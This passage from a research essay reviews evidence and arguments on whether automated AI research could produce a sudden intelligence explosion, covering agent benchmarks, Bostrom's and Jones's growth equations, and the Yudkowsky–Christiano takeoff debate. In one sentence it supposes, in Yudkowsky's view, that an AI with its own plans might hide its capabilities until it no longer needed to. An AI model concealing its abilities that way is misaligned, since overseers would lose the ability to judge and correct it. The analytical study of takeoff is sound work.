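The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 0.4 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.05 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.28, but a geometric mean of

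$$(0.4\times0.4\times0.05)^{1/3}=0.2$$

An agent therefore had to improve every benchmark to score well. The study also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

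Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted one untested idea while the agents could learn from the scores of about 150 methods. Picking the best of so many attempts also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of random error, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one standard deviation too high.

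Another part of the study gives better evidence about choosing a direction. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, so human suggestions about where to begin gave no measurable benefit on these problems.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no ready-made way to score the answers. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper worthy of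 a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their computing setup. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up quickly when the tests failed, and turned to writing up negative results. On the detection question, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

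One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims, even though they had the time and money to start again.

This is a sample of two. The markers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second run on the detection question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed most of the same failings. Newer models have come out, so the verdict may already be out of date.

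But Opus 4.8 did very well in the alignment study and very badly in the conference study, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between its results. The most likely explanation is feedback. An agent in the alignment study learned soon after each half-hour of training whether it had made progress, while an agent in the conference study had to judge for itself what would count as progress and did this badly.

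### Choosing experiments and predicting results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. It used eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and a clear score. A person or a model decided which experiments to run, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code in both cases. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the standard for comparison.

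The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly for salary. So the best model now chooses experiments of this kind at least as well as good researchers do, for about a thirtieth of the price.

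Here too, the machine's success depended on feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never faced the harder version. The best experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The experts began by measuring how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

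Researchers who can predict that an experiment will fail don't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The baseline was a naive guess that the next score would equal the last. The best models closed about half the gap between that baseline and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

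In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues had language models and human experts predict which of two published ideas had done better in tests. On language research, their specially trained system was right 64 per cent of the time and the experts 49 per cent. Ordinary models did no better than chance. GovAI also lists predicting which research ideas will work among the tasks AI sometimes does better than experts. But the experts in Wen's study did no better than chance either, so beating them required only modest skill. The system could still save a lot of computing time for a laboratory with thousands of ideas to sort.

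Models are less dependable as judges of novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compares their verdicts with those of human reviewers on 1,381 research ideas. The models gave reasons similar to the reviewers' but often reached different conclusions.

One cause may be that the models already know the ideas from the papers that proposed them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports on how six AI systems judged ideas from papers submitted to conferences in 2022 and 2023. The systems described 58 per cent of the ideas that reviewers had found most novel as already studied, but only 28 per cent of those they had found least novel. A separate check suggested that the models recognised 72 per cent of the most novel ideas.

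Current models also disagree with each other about which ideas are new. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 classified 387 of 415 proposed experiments as distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol classified 298 as distinct. Their agreement was 0.27 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single model's classification is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new, whether a person or a machine proposed it.

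### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out by playing what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score takes into account how many actions people need. People have solved every game, though perhaps no single person could solve them all.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 0.5 per cent for the best model in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra achieved that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of the history it sees. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that history.

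Because the model was the same, the 37-point gap must come from the software around it. GPT-6 Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, but often failed when the standard harness managed its record of what had happened. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one is a better guide to what the whole system can do.

It also shows how much good record-keeping can make up for a model's inability to learn permanently from experience, at least within one game. Unlike these games, research has no goal that someone has put there to be found, and it may take months to learn that a guess was wrong.

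Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems with known answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025, and that 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best models. Epoch had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but that can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

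By contrast, models have solved very few of the open Erdős problems in Epoch's other set. Open problems may be harder, but a solver who knows that a Tier 4 problem has a definite answer can also rule out many unproductive approaches.

### Could a model rediscover what people found?

One way to test whether a model can produce original ideas is to train it only on knowledge from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing the test would be impressive, but it would be hard to interpret a failure. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a frontier model, so the model might fail simply because it had too little training data.

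Zhong and colleagues ran a more modest version, in which agents could search only papers published by the end of 2025. They compared the agents' proposals with what people published from January to August 2026. Two of the six models, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, had finished training before 2026, so their training data could not have included the later papers.

A language model compared proposals and papers on points such as the problem, the approach and the research plan. In the field of machine-learning systems, Llama 4 Scout's most successful set of 300 proposals matched 12 per cent of the new papers on the problem and 1.3 per cent on the approach. Human papers from 2026 matched one another on the problem 28 per cent of the time and on the approach 4 per cent of the time. Averaged over all models and subjects, the proposals reached 18 per cent of the human level.

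A model working on the same problem as human researchers may propose a different solution. A 2026 paper dealt with programs that predict how their surroundings will behave and must adapt when those surroundings change. Its method leaves the original program untouched and trains a small addition to it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the same approach in one attempt, but in another it proposed storing past observations and looking them up. The model came out in July 2026, so its training data may have included the paper, and the matching proposal may not be an independent rediscovery.

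Matching few human ideas is also weak evidence that a model's ideas are poor, since a truly original proposal would match nothing. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) distinguishes recovering a published idea from having one that experts consider novel. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the worst ratings from reviewers. However, the reviewers expected proposals that matched no human idea to succeed even less often than the others, so most of these were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked.

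### Execution, selection and new concepts

Machines are now strong at execution. Opus 4.8 did all the engineering even in the projects that failed, so people's remaining advantage in AI research is unlikely to be in execution. How well machines choose ideas depends much more on the task. When results can be scored quickly and reliably, agents can find good methods without human guidance, partly because they can try so many. On tasks that lack such a score, they have tended to abandon good questions too early and defend poor answers for too long.

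There is much less evidence about conceptual novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs or any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours of computing on a fixed problem probably gives anyone little chance to invent a concept, so the result does not show that people are better at it. The Riemann proof came from a much longer effort, but no human team worked under the same conditions for comparison.

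How much these weaknesses would slow an intelligence explosion depends on what most AI research involves. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents like those in the alignment study could already do much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

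## Would the step past human ability be sudden or gradual?

Long before AI agents could take on research projects, people reasoned from first principles about what would happen once machines could improve themselves. They often confused whether progress would be discontinuous with whether it would be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a jump, in which AI's ability or its rate of improvement changes abruptly, from growth that is smooth but very fast. A takeoff that lasted six months could be either. Writers also differ on what counts as a "fast" takeoff. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term only for a takeoff that lasts minutes to days, and would call one that took three months "moderate".

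### From Good's argument to a growth rate

Good's deduction has five steps, although he left the fourth unstated:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design a better machine than people could.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and people would fall far behind.

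The argument's last step does not follow, because improvements can continue forever and still produce only a small total gain. If the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, and each later percentage gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Progress can also be slow when the gains stay the same size. If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last but takes twice as long to design, and the first takes a month, ten rounds take 85 years and produce a machine 2.6 times as good as the original.

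Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines two attempts to fill this gap. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

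The other attempt is Bostrom's, in his 2014 book:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The rule is close to a definition, so everything depends on how the two quantities change as the machine improves. Bostrom considered a case in which the machine's own effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, $I$, and recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. Suppose the machine starts at $I=1$ and contributes as much effort as its human designers, who could double its intelligence every 18 months on their own. With time $t$ in months,

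$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\ln 2}{18}\,(1+I)\,I,\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(t)=\frac{2^{t/18}}{2-2^{t/18}}$$

Intelligence then doubles in seven and a half months and reaches infinity at 18 months, matching the figures Thorstad quotes from the book. But the result is extremely sensitive to the assumption about recalcitrance. The table varies only that assumption and keeps the starting speed the same.

| As the machine improves, each further unit of intelligence | Time to a thousandfold gain |
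|---|---|
| gets easier, in proportion to $I$ | just under 18 months |
| stays equally hard | about 13 years |
| gets harder, in proportion to $I$ | about 2,100 years |

Bostrom supported the first row with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reasoned that if constant effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad objects that twice as many transistors do not make a computer twice as intelligent, and that the effort was not constant, since keeping up the same pace took 18 times as much semiconductor research in 2014 as in 1971. These are strong objections to using Moore's law this way, but they don't establish which row describes AI research. Economists have tried to estimate that separately.

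Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving system should either stall or improve explosively, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes how Yudkowsky later defended this view against Christiano. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it, so progress would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001.

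However, the two reactions hardly differ at first. After 100 rounds, one is about a tenth weaker than at the start and the other about a tenth stronger. A nuclear reaction can quickly grow out of control because it can go through thousands of rounds a second, whereas a new frontier model takes weeks or months to train. AI systems can make smaller improvements to their own software faster than that, but crossing the threshold would look sudden only if the rounds were very short or each one brought a large gain.

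### Apes, people and spare computers

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and people. He says they share 95 per cent of their DNA, yet chimpanzees can do almost none of what reaching the Moon requires. In a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he argued that natural selection shaped our brains for tasks like chipping flint and outwitting other people, and that the result happened to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He concluded that a small change to a mind's design can bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers might find such a change by accident.

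Alexander adds that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and people roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived seven million years ago, and animals have been evolving for about 500 million years. He calculates that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though he admits that the comparison is forced.

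Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technology, so it could leave an easy route to science unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap, but only because of the earlier neglect. AI developers want useful machines, so they would take any such opportunity as soon as they noticed it.

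*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this answer into two claims: that humanity's rise would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. The second claim seems right for abilities that developers can measure, such as programming. It is less certain for the ability to judge what counts as progress on an open question, where Kirgis and colleagues found agents very weak. If someone found a way to train this ability, it could improve abruptly.

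The human example was also less sudden than it looks. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years but took up farming only in the last 12,000 or so. Evidently they needed knowledge built up over thousands of generations as well as a better brain. Machines could skip much of that wait by reading what people have already learned. But language models already do this, so part of the leap may have already happened.

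Another argument for a sudden step is that the computing power may already be in place when someone finds a better algorithm. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Suppose companies have filled their data centres with chips to run an inefficient kind of AI, and someone then finds an algorithm that does the same work with a thousandth of the computing. The same chips could immediately run a thousand times as many copies.

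The usual reply is that the first version of a new algorithm is rarely efficient. Developers eager for an early result will run it on their largest computers while it still barely works. Much of the spare hardware would then be in use before the algorithm reached human level, and later efficiency gains would arrive one at a time. A hardware overhang therefore leads to a jump only if most of the efficiency gain comes in one step.

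### A compact algorithm waiting to be found

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might work, argued that AI would pass human ability in one step. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning system. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

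Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could run on one gaming graphics chip, and that people could train it on one too. Once such AI does something impressive that language models cannot, he expects superintelligence to take at most 30 more person-years of research and at most two calendar years. He reasons that language models get close to human level by imitating human text, and may get stuck there. He expects a system that has to work everything out for itself to be unimpressive for a long time, but thinks that whatever takes it to human level should also take it further.

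Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an incomplete version of the new algorithm would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models, making the change more gradual. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also doubts that a simple core implies quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which still took many years of research.

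Byrnes and Greenblatt both cite the board game Go. Byrnes notes that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that this later improvement took 30 to 300 times as much computing, and points out that Go programs in general took years to get from ordinary to champion level. When AI matches top human experts, he expects smaller returns, with each tenfold increase in computing adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

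Byrnes compared his undiscovered algorithm to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which might turn out to be simple even though nobody had found one despite a million-dollar prize. He also expected language models to remain mundane research tools, like search engines. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and several independent Lean checking programs accepted it, so Byrnes probably underestimated language models. A much more efficient algorithm could still exist, as he claims, but the proof makes it more likely that language models will help find it and will have changed the world by then.

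### Many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and argued that the change would be gradual. As Alexander summarises his view, AI would transform the world as farming and industry did, over decades and through the work of many people. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, each invention giving other inventors something to build on, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. On this view, no one project could outpace the whole economy, because it would depend on too many innovations from elsewhere.

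Yudkowsky replied that human brains stayed roughly the same throughout industrialisation. If minds ran a million times faster, he argued, they could live through the time from Socrates to Turing in 21 hours, and it would be strange if they still took 18 months to develop the next generation of chips. Alexander concedes the principle but notes that at such speeds other inputs would limit progress. Faster thinking by its designers doesn't make a factory quicker to build, so Yudkowsky's reply is much stronger for software than for hardware. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of scanned human brains, which now looks unlikely.

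In 2018 Christiano argued that the step would be gradual, because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI, he added, would still have enormous effects. Yudkowsky agreed that worse versions usually come first, but rejected the claim about their effects. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes could not fly under power at all, and that in the year before Bitcoin, no digital currency with nearly all of its ideas had a tenth as many transactions.

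*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests when to expect sudden or gradual progress. Early guns were worse than crossbows and improved gradually, because many people worked on them and each refinement helped a little. Aircraft arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were trying to build them. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly despite a vast effort, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not. AI now attracts far too much effort to resemble early flight, but it could still advance abruptly if intelligence has a threshold like that of a chain reaction. So far the main evidence for such a threshold is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

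To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today.

A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still be very quick. The calculation assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

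| Year | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Total output | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |

Total output first doubles in a single year between year 0 and year 1. It almost doubles over the four years before that, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI goes from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast. The economist Tom Davidson's model, which Alexander describes in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also predicts smooth but rapid change. AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent in about three years, and would be significantly superhuman within another year.

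Yudkowsky thinks the test could fail even if the underlying technology improves smoothly. Regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and an AI with plans of its own might conceal how capable it was until it no longer needed to. In either case, output would stay on trend until very late. But regulators can only block uses that need their permission, and a company can use AI to write software or improve its own models without it.

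### Does intelligence depend on its setting?

François Chollet, the software engineer who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, quotes much of the essay and gives Yudkowsky's answers. Part of Chollet's case was the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies equally to brains and machines. His more interesting argument was that intelligence belongs to a wider system of body, surroundings and culture, so nobody can make a "brain in a jar" arbitrarily intelligent. He doubted that a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, and noted that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence.

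Yudkowsky answered that human children almost always grow up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could do without them. He argued that the lack of such a brain is therefore weak evidence about what an engineer could build. He again used Go as his example. Human masters learn from a vast store of past games, and DeepMind's first champion program, AlphaGo, also started from such records. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and reached a far higher level after three days of playing against itself.

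Go is an unusually favourable example because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. It can't simulate a new material or a patient nearly as well, so Chollet's point about surroundings still has force in those cases. His point about culture is weaker because language models absorb a great deal of human culture through text.

Chollet also observed that science already improves itself. Discoveries give scientists better instruments and theories, which lead to further discoveries, yet progress has been roughly steady while the number of researchers has grown enormously. This is a good counterexample to the idea that any self-improving system must improve ever faster. But scientists' brains have not improved along with their instruments, and nobody can copy a good scientist. If machines became the researchers, each improvement could make them both better and more numerous. Science's record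 suggests that new ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than an automated workforce could.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad doubts that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His five reasons have quite different implications for a takeoff that is fast but limited.

He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the history of world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population this year is a little over 8 billion. This is an excellent reason not to extend a curve forever, but it is a weaker objection to the prediction that AI will make several years' progress in a few months and then slow down, because that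 requires a much shorter burst of growth.

Physical limits are also mainly an argument against unlimited growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that pushing more energy through a circuit overheats it. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on a tiny fraction of a data centre's electricity. A takeoff could progress far before reaching those limits.

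Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find could count against both kinds of growth, depending on how quickly the difficulty rises. Drug companies won approval for over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. For chips, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means that each doubling of chip density took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If automation multiplied research effort by a thousand, that would offset about 50 such increases. Diminishing returns of this strength would eventually slow an explosion but would not prevent one from starting. Thorstad accepts that they may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

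That calculation assumes that a thousand times the effort produces results a thousand times faster, but bottlenecks could limit the gain. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the work can speed up and the rest cannot. However fast the nine-tenths become, the whole process can be at most ten times faster. This rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still compress ten years of AI progress into one. If half the work could not speed up, the process could at most double in speed, and there would be no explosion. Bottlenecks could therefore prevent a fast takeoff, but only if a large part of AI research is hard to automate.

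Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. However, Elo points are as arbitrary a unit as points on Epoch's index. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. The argument still shows that hardware alone is unlikely to produce a fast takeoff. Companies can't multiply their computing power by ten every few months, so most of the gain would have to come from better software.

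Thorstad makes a strong case against growth towards infinity. His best reasons to doubt that machines could go from human level to far beyond it in months are bottlenecks and the rising difficulty of research, but both depend on quantities he leaves unsettled.

### What has happened since 2018

The years since Christiano's essay have mostly gone as he expected. Developers released a long series of weaker language models before the current ones, and several companies in the United States and China now sell competing systems. Yudkowsky had expected powerful AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Much of their 2021 discussion was about a hypothetical world in which investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Technology companies now spend that much every year, although machines still cannot do most jobs unaided.

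AI's ability to improve itself has also developed gradually. Alexander found it implausible that any AI able to do two-thirds of the work in important AI research would also be able to do all of it, and experience has supported him. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but failed at the research as a whole.

Christiano's prediction about the economy has not yet been tested. World output is still growing at roughly its usual rate, with no sign yet of either a four-year or a one-year doubling. This also fits Yudkowsky's view, since he expected growth to stay on trend until very late.

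Yudkowsky's side was right that abilities people care about can improve very abruptly. The second version of AlphaFold, in 2020, was good enough to replace some laboratory work, which the first was not. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very low to nearly perfect in 14 months. A test score can shoot up like this while the underlying ability rises steadily, as the curve behind Epoch's index implies. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, it is the subject of a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Even if a trend is smooth, it is hard to predict from it when important abilities will arrive without knowing where on the trend they lie.

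Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, so the result favours him by about two to one. That is modest evidence, and it bears more on how soon machines would master contest mathematics than on whether their progress would be sudden. The two men struggled to find a better bet because Yudkowsky also expects fairly steady growth until shortly before the jump.

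## Under what conditions would self-improving AI research keep accelerating?

Bostrom's rule gives anything from 18 months to 2,100 years for a thousandfold gain in intelligence, depending on how quickly further gains get harder. Economists who study self-improving AI use a similar equation, but they replace "intelligence" with how much useful work AI software gets out of a given amount of computing hardware, which is easier to measure. They ask whether AI could keep progress speeding up with no growth in human researchers or hardware. They hold hardware fixed because, as GovAI explains, new chips and factories take years, while a company can put better software to work on its own research almost at once.

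### An equation for research that feeds itself

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain why a fast-growing number of researchers had produced only steady economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $t$ is time, in suitable units. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency:

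$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes the gain from having more researchers at once. It is usually less than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 1.52 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.3, then each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers make progress 0.81 times as fast as before.

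While people do the research, $L$ depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, $L$ depends on $A$, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. A doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 through the extra labour and by 0.81 because new ideas become harder to find, so overall the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.23. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12/1.23, or about 9.7 months.

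In general, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress therefore accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which is the same as saying that

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1$$

Economists call $r$ the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The table varies only $\beta$, keeping $\lambda$ at 0.6 and the first doubling at 12 months.

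| $\beta$ | $r$ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 18 months | 28 months | 122 years |

When $r$ is 2, each doubling takes 0.812 times as long as the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time:

$$12\,(1+0.812+0.812^2+\dots)=\frac{12}{1-0.812}\approx64\text{ months}$$

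Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient in a little over five years. But the thirtieth doubling would have to take 21 hours and the fiftieth 20 minutes, whereas training a frontier model can currently take three months or more. The equation must therefore omit something that becomes important later, such as the time an experiment takes or a physical limit on efficiency. At some point $r$ must fall below 1. The equation may still describe the first few doublings well, just as a formula for the growth of bacteria works until they run out of food.

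For a very long time, human population growth was a loop of this kind. More people had more ideas, and better farming and medicine then supported more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Von Foerster's curve extended this pattern to an infinite population in 2026. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which nobody could have predicted from the curve.

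### Estimating the returns

Economists can estimate $r$ from periods when a technology improved at a steady rate. If $L^\lambda/A^\beta$ stays constant, its top and bottom must grow at the same rate, so $\lambda$ times the growth rate of labour, $g_L$, equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$. Rearranging gives

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

So one counts how many times the technology doubled and divides by how many times the research effort doubled.

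The best-known data on other industries come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which is also the source of the 18-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014. That rise is just over four doublings, and the density of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same period, so $r$ was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so steady growth needs twice the research effort every 13 years. If the economy's productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year, it rises by about a fifth in that time, or 0.28 of a doubling, so $r$ is only about 0.3. GovAI points out that they measured research effort as spending, which includes equipment as well as staff, so their data give a higher $r$ than extra labour alone would.

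The value of $r$ for chips is far above 1, yet chips did not improve explosively, because better chips did not do the research themselves. Companies had to hire the extra researchers, and the supply of engineers did not double each time chips became twice as good. A high $r$ leads to acceleration only when the technology supplies its own research labour.

For AI, GovAI relies on figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), published with Epoch AI as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and output by estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of $r$ for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Other researchers have obtained similar but equally uncertain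 figures, and Tadepalli (2026) compares several of them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied several kinds of AI software in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, and concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration was plausible. Davidson then built a more detailed model with Thomas Houlden.

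| Study | Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
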